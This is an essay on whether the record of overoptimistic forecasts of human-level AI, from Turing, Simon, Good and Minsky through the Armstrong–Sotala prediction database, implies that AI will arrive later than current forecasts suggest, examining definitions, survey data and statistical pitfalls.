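# Past overoptimism about human-level AI and the probability that it arrives late

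## What the argument from past predictions claims

Human-level AI is a machine that can do nearly all the cognitive work a human can. Researchers have forecast its arrival since the 1950s, and every twentieth-century date they named passed without it. Some people argue that this record shows a history of over-hype, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well, and late arrival is likelier than forecasters think. Luke Muehlhauser encountered this argument while studying AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he describes it in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016).

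### What counts as human-level

Writers also call human-level AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and they define it differently. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) used one of the strictest definitions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large survey of AI researchers. They asked when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Under that definition, a single task that machines cannot yet do better and more cheaply is enough to delay the date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers carried out in 2019, uses a looser definition for most respondents, under which machines together need only do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

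Other definitions are based on jobs. In a companion study, Muehlhauser (2016) proposed one that requires a machine to do 95 percent of the occupations on the official United States list as well as the median paid worker does, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone interested in unemployment might instead ask for 70 percent of occupations at human cost, while someone afraid of losing control of AI might pick out a few jobs, such as AI research and computer security, and ignore cost. Machines meeting these different definitions could arrive many years apart.

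Even asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the forecasts a great deal. Grace and colleagues' respondents, taken together, gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but a 50 percent chance of full automation of labor only by 2116. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defines full automation of labor as the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. A job is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, says that the answers depend heavily on the framing of the question. This explanation fits better than the one the review gives at another point, that firms need time to deploy machines, because the definition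 concerns only what people could build.

A third approach is to test whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a demanding version that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected a machine to pass in 2029. Three judges each interview one machine and three humans for two hours apiece, and the machine passes if at least two judges take it for a human. The test gives a clear result, but passing it and running a laboratory may require different abilities.

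Forecasters may also have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability from its widespread use, and both from measurable effects on the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

The idea of AGI is still useful, even though its boundary is unclear. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, which hikers can see plainly from the valley but whose edge they cannot find once they are in the mist. He notes that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the leading systems already count as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but concedes that the question is now debatable. Anyone who wants to measure how wrong the old forecasts were has to decide what counts as AGI, because the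 size of a forecaster's error depends on the machine that forecaster meant.

### Dates, medians and tails

An arrival forecast is a stated date for human-level AI, or a probability distribution over dates. Its horizon is the number of years from when the forecast is made to the predicted date.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives human-level AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 30 percent from 2031 to 2035, 15 percent from 2036 to 2040, 10 percent from 2041 to 2045, 15 percent from 2046 to 2065, and 10 percent after 2065 or never. The first two figures add up to 50 percent, so the median arrival date is the end of 2035. The horizon of the median, meaning the time from the forecast to that date, is nine years. The right tail is the part of the distribution well after the median, here perhaps the 25 percent beyond 2045.

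Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive tend to have a long tail on the late side, because it can't arrive before today but there is no limit on how late it can be. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts for the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, allowing any year up to 5000. The median answer was 2040, but a minority of very late answers pulled the average up to 2081. Those figures describe the spread between people, but one person's distribution can have the same lopsided shape. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI very soon. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, yet he sees only a 27 percent chance of it by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

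Some forecasters leave less room for a late arrival. Müller and Bostrom also surveyed the hundred most cited living AI scientists, whose median answers were 2024 for a 10 percent chance of human-level AI, 2050 for a 50 percent chance and 2070 for a 90 percent chance. The twenty years between the 50 and 90 percent dates are fewer than the twenty-six between the 10 and 50 percent dates. Each date is a separate median, so no single scientist may have given all three. Someone impressed by the old failures would call this kind of forecast too narrow.

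### The premises

The argument from past predictions runs as follows.

1. Past forecasters expected human-level AI too soon.
2. Today's forecasters resemble past forecasters in the respects that led them to expect it too soon.
3. Therefore today's forecasts are probably too early, or too narrow on the late side.

Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. Someone who in 1960 named the year 2050 is so far neither right nor wrong. A list of failed predictions would therefore contain only premature ones even if forecasters as a group had no leaning either way. There are well-known predictions whose dates have passed, but to show that forecasters leaned early, one has to know what share of all forecasts named dates that have already passed, and how those forecasts were collected. Sarma and colleagues make the related point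 that no one can score forecasters on the arrival of AGI itself, because it has not happened.

The resemblance between past and present forecasters is harder to establish. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, writes that overconfident predictions are "as old as the field itself". She adds that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, brought a new round of optimism after about 2010. This is good evidence that optimism recurs, but weaker evidence that the cause of the earlier errors has recurred too, which the argument requires.

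Muehlhauser suggests one cause that would not depend on the technology of the day. He thinks that people who have no idea how long something will take may tend to place it ten to fifty years away. Less than ten years seems too soon when there is no clear path to the goal, and more than fifty seems overconfident when there is no specific obstacle. People who forecast this way would keep roughly the same horizon whenever they were asked, so the predicted date would get about a year later every year. Judging by eye from a chart of forecasts, Muehlhauser thought the median had moved at about that rate. Other analysts report that forecasters tend to place human-level AI within a narrower range, fifteen to twenty-five years ahead.

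The recent surveys do not settle whether the habit persists. For machines that can do every task, the aggregate forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The horizon fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24, which counts against the idea that forecasters always give the same number of years. But 24 years is within the range where forecasts have supposedly always clustered.

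Defenders of today's forecasts reply that forecasters in the deep-learning era have evidence their predecessors lacked, such as measured trends in computing power and in how models improve with it. They add that recent forecasts have often underestimated progress. For example, they say, progress has been faster than a 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed. Sarma and colleagues report that the model's median forecast was around 2050.

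### A later median and a fatter tail

The argument's conclusion is that forecasters should move their median later or add probability to very late dates. These are different corrections, though people often overlook the "or". The table applies each to the invented forecast above.

| Arrival | Original forecast | Later median | Fatter right tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
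| 2031–2035 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| 2041–2045 | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 2046–2065 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| After 2065, or never | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Median | end of 2035 | end of 2040 | end of 2035 |

In the "later median" column, the median moves five years later and the chance of arrival by 2030 halves, but the probabilities beyond 2045 don't change. In the "fatter right tail" column, the chance of arrival after 2065 doubles, but the chance of arrival in the next nine years stays the same. A forecaster can make both changes, but an argument for one is not necessarily an argument for the other.

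The right correction depends on the pattern of past errors. If nearly all past forecasts were too early by a similar amount, the record supports shifting the whole distribution later, but if some were roughly right and others wildly wrong, it supports widening the distribution. Similarly, someone whose builder always finishes three months late should add three months to the builder's date, while someone whose builder usually finishes on time but overruns by years on one job in five should keep the date and set money aside for a long delay.

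In a stricter sense, a "fat tail" is a tail whose probability shrinks more slowly than an exponential. Suppose the chance that human-level AI has still not arrived falls exponentially, halving every ten years. After sixty years it is 1.6 percent. Now suppose instead that the chance after *t* years is 10/(10 + *t*). The median is still ten years, but the chance after sixty years is 14 percent. Two forecasters could therefore name the same median year and differ by a factor of nine on the chance that human-level AI takes more than sixty years.

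In practice, too, some people conclude from past mispredictions that the timing is uncertain without concluding that AI will arrive late. Google DeepMind's safety paper cites the "underwhelming track record" of AI forecasters, along with other famous mispredictions about technology. It concludes that the timing is uncertain, that nobody should put too much weight on any one trajectory, and that highly capable AI before 2030 remains plausible. In case such AI does come early, the paper restricts its plan to safety measures that a developer could put in place at any time. In 2016, Muehlhauser also concluded mainly that only very wide intervals were appropriate, and his own 70 percent interval ran from 10 to 120 years. Ord favors a wide interval too, though more because today's experts disagree than because old forecasts failed. For AI that is doubling the pace of science and technology and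 could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, his median is 2038 and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

The difference matters to anyone choosing between work that produces results quickly and work that takes longer, such as founding a research field. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that such AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. In the invented forecast, a project that produces results at the end of 2035 has a 50 percent chance of being in time. Moving the median later raises that chance to 70 percent, while fattening the tail leaves it at 50. One commenter on Ord's essay replied that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because those scenarios are riskier and work aimed at them has more leverage.

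## What researchers predicted from 1950 to the mid-1980s

Most people know the early forecasts of human-level AI from single sentences quoted long afterwards. Muehlhauser reviewed many of the original texts and several histories of the field, and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that people commonly exaggerate it. The original forecasts also describe very different machines, from a chess champion to a machine that could take over the hardest problems of science.

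### Turing's conversation test

The mathematician Alan Turing was among the first to name a date. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a human and a machine trying to pass as human, and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

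Turing's 1950 prediction requires much less than human-level AI. The machine has to fool three in ten interrogators for five minutes, whereas each interview in Kurzweil's version of the test lasts two hours.

Turing also predicted that the computer would have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer of his day. Ordinary home computers had more storage than that by 2000, but nobody knew how to program one to play the game as well as he had predicted.

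Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. This prediction is harder to judge because it concerns how people talk. He presented both claims as conjectures and defended publishing them by arguing that conjectures suggest useful lines of research.

### Simon's ten years and twenty years

In 1956 a small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College for the summer workshop that started the field of AI. In the opening of their proposal, reprinted in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, they hoped that ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. This was very optimistic for one summer, but they didn't predict in that passage when machines would match people. John McCarthy, one of the organizers, recalled fifty years later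 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than they had thought.

Dates came the next year from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs that could find proofs of mathematical theorems. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a talk that Simon had given to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957. Simon predicted that within ten years:

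- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reports that IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the feat took forty years instead of ten, and vastly more powerful computers than Simon had. The other predictions are harder to score, because someone has to decide which theorems are important and which music is good. The blog's version of the psychology prediction stops at "qualitative statements", which would make it almost empty,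 since nearly any theory in psychology contains some. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the whole sentence, in which the statements are about computer programs.

Each of the four predictions extended something a program could already do. Several computers could play rudimentary chess. Simon and Newell's own program found proofs, and researchers were using it to predict how people solve problems. A computer at the University of Illinois had composed music, and a judge whom Simon trusted found it interesting. Simon warned his audience that such successes were "still very few", but he misjudged how far a first success was from a complete one.

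Simon made a fifth claim in the talk that, unlike the other four, concerned human-level AI. He said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date. Muehlhauser infers from the ten-year predictions around the remark that Simon expected highly general machines within a few decades. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the talk.

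Simon's most famous forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because the surrounding passage relies on the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. Simon expected people in 1980 to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unusual problem-solving, and face-to-face services. He also expected them to do "somewhat less" of an organization's daily work and somewhat more of the maintenance of its systems.

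The context softens Simon's forecast less than it may seem to. He distinguished what would be technologically possible from what would be economical. These can differ because people can keep a comparative advantage in jobs that machines are able to do, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary because her own time is worth more in court. Simon's twenty-year claim was about technology. Taken literally, it was a forecast of human-level ability by 1980, and it was wrong. But it was not a forecast that machines would do everything more cheaply than people, which the strict definition in the recent surveys of AI researchers requires.

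### Good's four forecasts

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, predicted when such machines would arrive at least four times in eleven years, and he gave more thought than the others to how uncertain he was.

His first forecast is in an IBM research report, Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. As Muehlhauser quotes it, Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about thirteen to thirty years, or 1972 to 1989. But his guess assumed that people would build such a brain within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he meant a 60 percent chance, for example, he was leaving a 40 percent chance that it would take more than a century or never happen, which the twenty-year figure alone omits.

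In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part of reaching human-level AI would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one that matched the baby Newton only a little more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one, after which science would advance explosively. Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, based on the ten billion neurons in the human cortex.

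This argument gives the order of events but not how long each would take, so the date of 1978 doesn't follow from it. Good also allowed that machines might reach a limit and remain merely very useful for finding information, translating languages and writing uninspired music, but he again thought it "odds on" that there was no such limit.

Good's third forecast was that people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Muehlhauser dates the forecast to 1965, but according to a note in Good (1966), Good wrote the first draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, so he was looking about 36 years ahead. In 1970 he gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

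If the useful brain of 1959 and the ultraintelligent machine of 1970 are roughly comparable, Good's central date moved fifteen years later in eleven years, from twenty years ahead to twenty-four. He revised in the right direction before any of his dates had passed, but by too little. His last range ended in 2004, 22 years ago, and his central date of 1994 is already off by more than three times the ten-year margin he allowed. Moving the forecast a few years later would not have made it correct, and the range was much too narrow.

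### Minsky's predictions and the *Life* quotation

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, at age 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, so his own lifetime extended 55 years past the forecast. The word "may" also makes the forecast nearly impossible to refute.

Minsky defended similar views on a panel that year. He thought the IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung phone from 2015 does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Minsky also offered bets on how well the machine could eventually read print and handwriting. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live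 so long?"

By 1967 Minsky was less guarded, and was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, which puts his deadline in the mid-1990s. This is perhaps the clearest failure of the early forecasts, because the claim was broad and unhedged, and his meaning is not in dispute.

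The table lists the forecasts that came with a date or something close to one. No machine met any of them in time.

| Forecaster and year | What a machine would do | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Fool three interrogators in ten for five minutes | About 2000 | 50 years |
| Simon, 1957 | Become world chess champion | 1967 | 10 years |
| Good, 1959 | Serve as a really useful artificial brain | About 1979 | 20 years |
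| Simon, 1960 | Do any work that a man can do | 1980 | 20 years |
| Good, 1962 | Set off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
| Good, mid-1960s | Far surpass any person intellectually | By the end of 2000 | About 36 years |
| Minsky, 1967 | Master all but a few compartments of intellect | Mid-1990s | 25 to 30 years |
| Good, 1970 | Far surpass any person intellectually | About 1994 | 24 years |

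The table omits a more extreme forecast because Minsky denied making it. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that within months of that it would be a genius. Darrach added that other researchers found this somewhat wishful and commonly said they needed fifteen years.

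Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. According to two histories of AI, Minsky protested in writing when he saw it. He called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described seeing the robot roll down the hall though the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey, which could barely get along a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months without instructions.

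Nobody should use the quotation as evidence, because the errors about Shakey and Turing are serious and don't depend on Minsky's word. His protest is weaker grounds for rejecting it, since he had a reason to disown a failed forecast and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the protest. The shortest forecast for human-level AI in Minsky's own writing is a generation.

In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. Minsky later recalled holding much the same view around 1970. People sometimes cite McCarthy's remark to show that the founders were realistic all along, but Muehlhauser could not find it in any source before 1977. A 1988 book says McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within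 a decade. That account is also second-hand, and was written 25 years later, but Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy began with expectations similar to Simon's and Minsky's. If so, McCarthy gave such a wide range in 1977 because he had learned from the intervening years.

### What other researchers expected

The forecasts so far are ones that people chose to make public. Most early papers on AI contain no estimate of how fast the field would move. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the published forecasts may make the field look more optimistic than it was.

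The best-known doubter was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published a long critique in 1965. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, expected "remarkable advances" in problem-solving programs over the next ten or twenty years. But he argued in 1961 that tasks such as recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer that would be very hard to invent. In 1963 he wrote that the day when machines became smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it came at all.

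The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider is a less clear example of caution. In 1960 he reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He added that people and computers might think in partnership for ten years or 500. Muehlhauser counts this among the more conservative views of the time, and the range is wide, but the study group's date was only twenty years away, the same interval Simon gave.

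Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the hype at the time if he had spent fewer than fifteen hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists like Simon and Minsky. With more than forty hours of serious study, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, but he admits that he can't read the old arguments without knowing how things turned out. He also looked for other pessimistic forecasts by AI scientists and didn't find any in the time he had.

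A poll from 1972 gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, printed the answers only as a graph, but Muehlhauser gives the figures from a table that other researchers published the same year. They show when respondents expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human:

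| Expected wait | Share of respondents | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The median respondent expected human-level AI in twenty to fifty years, between 1992 and 2022.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noted in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that early AI predictions are famous for being absurdly optimistic, yet almost three quarters of these respondents had not yet been proved wrong. The last date in the middle group passed in 2022, so about six in ten respondents have now turned out to be too early. The respondents as a whole leaned towards optimism, but their error may be far smaller than Good's or Simon's. If the middle respondent meant 2022, that forecast is so far four years out, whereas Good's date of 1978 is 48 years out.

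The poll can't show what the field believed in 1960, when Simon was making his forecasts. Researchers may have been more hopeful then, since by 1972 they had seen some sobering results. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, and respondents apparently did not say how confident they were. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so all anyone could do was record samples of opinion. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey on the question until 2005, so for more than thirty years this poll is the only known check on the prominent forecasters.

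### Why the field grew cautious in the 1970s

The obvious explanation for the change of mood is that governments cut funding. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the United States government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for research on them fell to almost nothing. The American defense research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI around 1973.

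In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), the applied mathematician James Lighthill surveyed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more funding applications. The government used his report as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities. Historians often call this period the first "AI winter".

But the cuts can't be the whole explanation. Michie's respondents answered in 1972, before the Lighthill report came out, and most of them already expected to wait more than twenty years. Histories of the field also differ on whether funding was scarce in the 1970s. One that Muehlhauser consulted describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years, in which the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up.

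The technical difficulties may have mattered more. Early programs searched through possible solutions, and the number of possibilities grows very fast with the size of the problem. Michie called this "combinatorial explosion" the natural enemy of everyone in the field. He gave the example of ethers, a type of chemical compound. An ether with sixteen carbon atoms has 151,375 possible structures, but one with twenty has more than eleven million. A program that handles a small demonstration can therefore be useless on a slightly larger problem. The computer engineer Danny Hillis, who first visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, remembered explosive growth and a feeling that general intelligence might be close. By the time he joined a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

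Researchers also had reasons to sound cautious regardless of what they believed. In June 1972, Michie and nine others met on Lake Como to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence, and said it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the period, describes this as disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. Bold forecasts were scarce after 1973, but this is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that researchers privately expected human-level AI to arrive later than they had before.

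### The expert systems boom

Some researchers got around the explosion by giving a program detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, so that it had less to search. The chemistry program DENDRAL combined stored rules about which molecules are stable with laboratory measurements, and for one twenty-carbon ether it cut the eleven million possible structures to one. Such programs came to be called expert systems. Their builders set aside general intelligence, at least temporarily, to make something useful.

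By the early 1980s expert systems were making money. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for its computers and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

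Muehlhauser thinks the evidence is mixed on whether the expert systems boom was a second wave of overoptimism about human-level AI, but he thinks the excitement was mostly about commercial products. A search for published forecasts found only three of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The search missed some forecasts, because Muehlhauser came across others while reading. But if the boom had been about human-level AI, we would expect many forecasts from its peak years.

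Journalists were sometimes less restrained than researchers. *Fortune* opened a 1982 article by asking whether AI was close to a breakthrough comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The rest of the article described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work, and in it the researcher Patrick Winston worried that a fad would raise "romantic expectations" and end in disappointment. In 1984, Minsky and others told *Fortune* that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques. The term "AI winter" comes from a panel that same year, where senior scientists warned colleagues that inflated expectations could cause a collapse.

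The two cycles of AI hype therefore involved different mistakes. In the 1980s, companies expected too much of narrow programs, which is a reason to be wary of sales forecasts. Counting that as another failed prediction of human-level AI makes the record of such failures look longer than it is.

The strongly overoptimistic forecasts came from a few prominent people between 1956 and 1973, chiefly Simon, Good and Minsky, and probably McCarthy in his early years. That judgment holds even if one discards the *Life* quotation and reads the rest in context. The only poll of their colleagues, taken at the end of the period, suggests that the colleagues were less overoptimistic.

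## The database of 95 predictions and the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year cluster

The predictions of a few famous people don't show how forecasters in general behave. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in a database of predictions going back to 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported that forecasters most often place human-level AI fifteen to twenty-five years ahead, and that experts, non-experts and people whose predictions had already failed all did the same. One of these findings came from a misread spreadsheet column, and another depends on an invalid comparison.

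### How Armstrong and Sotala built the database

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI, and they collected 257. Armstrong and Sotala counted as a prediction anything that narrows down what may happen in the future, so the total includes plans, warnings and arguments that machines can never think. Only 95 of the 257 indicated when human-level AI would arrive.

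The 95 were hard to compare. Very few forecasters had named a year by which human-level AI was 50 percent likely. Some gave ranges, and others gave dates for machines somewhat below or far above human level. Armstrong therefore reduced each entry to a single year, which he called the median estimate. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, listed his rules:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
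- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he took that year.
- If the source reported the opinions of several experts, he took the middle expert's date.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. The list contained about as many of one as of the other, and not many of either.

These rules still left Armstrong with judgment calls. Someone who expects AI "within forty years" may mean any time in that period, which gives a midpoint of twenty years and puts the forecast inside the cluster, or may mean forty years as a deadline, which puts it outside. AI Impacts later pointed out that Armstrong's method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the people who say them probably mean much the same thing.

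Armstrong published the data and encouraged readers to work out their own medians. He also found his own 2007 prediction in the list, which said AI would arrive in 2207. He no longer stood by that date, and he counted the prediction as a non-expert's.

### A peak at sixteen to twenty-five years

Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the forecasts to experts, and 21 of those (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Of the other 33 forecasts, 13 (39 percent) fell in the same range. They called the expert figure only "weak evidence" that experts prefer that range. People who cite the paper for the claim that AI is always twenty years away overstate its findings, since nearly two-thirds of all the forecasts fell outside the range.

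Armstrong chose this range after looking at the data. In his first report on the predictions, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), he was checking the stereotype that any new technology is twenty to thirty years away. The stereotype didn't quite fit, but he noticed that a range of fifteen to twenty-five years would. A range chosen this way will nearly always seem fuller than one chosen beforehand, because the analyst can place it where the forecasts are most concentrated.

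Even so, the peak is probably too large to be explained by Armstrong's choice of range. If the forecasts thinned out smoothly with distance, with half of them more than thirty years ahead, a quarter more than sixty, and so on, about 15 percent would fall between fifteen and twenty-five years ahead. No other rate of thinning would raise that share above 19 percent. In the database, it is 36 percent. This comparison exaggerates the peak somewhat, because few people predict human-level AI within the first few years, which raises the share of forecasts in later years.

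People who have the same evidence should give similar dates, so a peak in the predictions is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. It would be suspicious if the peak stayed the same number of years ahead as time passed, but detecting that requires forecasts from many different periods.

The disagreement among the forecasters is in some ways more informative. They often differed by fifty years, and twelve of the 95 predictions were for dates more than 75 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much more uncertain about any AI timeline. Their data support this advice mainly because the forecasters disagreed so much, which is a reason to widen a forecast but not to move it later.

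### The misread column

The public copy of the database has no column identifying experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the paper's count of 62 experts to the labels Sotala had given each forecast for the method behind it. He used eight labels, such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority", and exactly 62 of the 95 forecasts had the label "expert authority".

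As far as Grace could tell, a forecast got this label if an expert gave a date without further justification, or if a non-expert relied on the judgment of experts. An AI researcher who used a model to justify a date was therefore counted as a non-expert. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AI, were counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey the robot, was counted as an expert. Five people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups, so in some cases the paper was comparing experts with themselves.

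Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, and that the label was fairly closely related to expertise. But the paper compared people who gave reasons for their dates with people who didn't, rather than experts with non-experts. Its finding that experts and non-experts forecast alike therefore has no support. The two groups it did compare gave much the same dates, but Grace doubted that this means much, since whether someone gives a reason on a particular occasion may be fairly random.

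In a post titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala accepted the correction and explained that the error came from a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. He said it was found because he and Armstrong had made their data public. According to MIRI, a note warning readers of the error was added to the paper in October 2017, almost five years after publication.

Sotala argued that three points still supported the paper's broader conclusion that AI experts are not good at predicting when AI will arrive. Experts disagree widely with one another, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise is hard to develop in a task like this one. The paper judged the disagreement among experts from the same mislabelled entries, so the first point needs a small correction. Armstrong made it himself when he grouped the forecasters by what they actually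 did, and Grace published his results with her own correction.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Number of forecasts (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

Armstrong gave only the percentages. The numbers in the last column are the ones that reproduce all of them, including those in the bottom row. "AGI researchers" work specifically on general intelligence, and "AI researchers" are the rest of the field.

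Armstrong saw a clear tendency in every group except "others" to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead more often than at other distances. This is a fair reading for AGI researchers and futurists, though the groups are small, but it is doubtful for AI researchers. On the inferred numbers, six of them predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead and five predicted it more than 75 years ahead, so one different answer could have made the two equal. If forecasts thinned out smoothly with distance, as described above, and half fell beyond thirty years, 23 percent would fall 10 to 25 years ahead anyway.

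The new range is also wider, spanning fifteen years instead of the original ten. Each range contains 36 percent of the forecasts in its data, so the new range is less concentrated, with about 2.4 percent of forecasts per year instead of 3.6.

With the forecasters properly grouped, AI Impacts found that the median predicted date among statements from 2000 onwards was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for AI researchers and 2101 for the few "others". The paper had reported that expertise made no visible difference, but these medians differ by decades between occupations. The differences don't show which group was better informed.

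### Who got into the sample

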